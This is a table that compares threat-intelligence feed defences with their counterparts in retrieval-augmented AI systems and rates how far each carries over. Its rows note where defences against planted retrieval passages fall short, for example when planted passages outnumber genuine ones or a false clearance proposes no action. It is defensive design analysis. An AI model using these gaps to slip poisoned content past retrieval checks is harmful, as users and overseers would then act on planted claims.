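| Feed defence | Counterpart in RAG | Carries over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator fields and signatures | Signed documents, with a source stored for each passage | Fully | They identify the source but do not prove the claim in either system |
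| Source grades and confidence scores | Trust bands and authority scores | Partly | One grade covers a document with many claims |
| Allowlists | Approved documents and checks on proposed actions | Partly | They work on fixed collections and exact strings, not on open-ended prose |
| Ageing | Expiry dates for the addresses and domains in a report | Partly | Descriptions of methods can stay useful for years |
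| Corroboration | Separate answers combined by vote | Partly | Planted passages can outnumber genuine ones, especially on new threats |
| Alert-only trial | Replaying old questions | Not at all for reports on new domains | No old question would reveal the effect |
| Staging server | Staging index | Fully | Unchecked text stays out of the prompt, at the cost of delay |
| Approval before blocking | Approval of an assistant's actions | Partly | A false clearance may not propose any action |
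| Retraction | Removing a report and everything derived from it | Partly | Reworded copies are hard to find |
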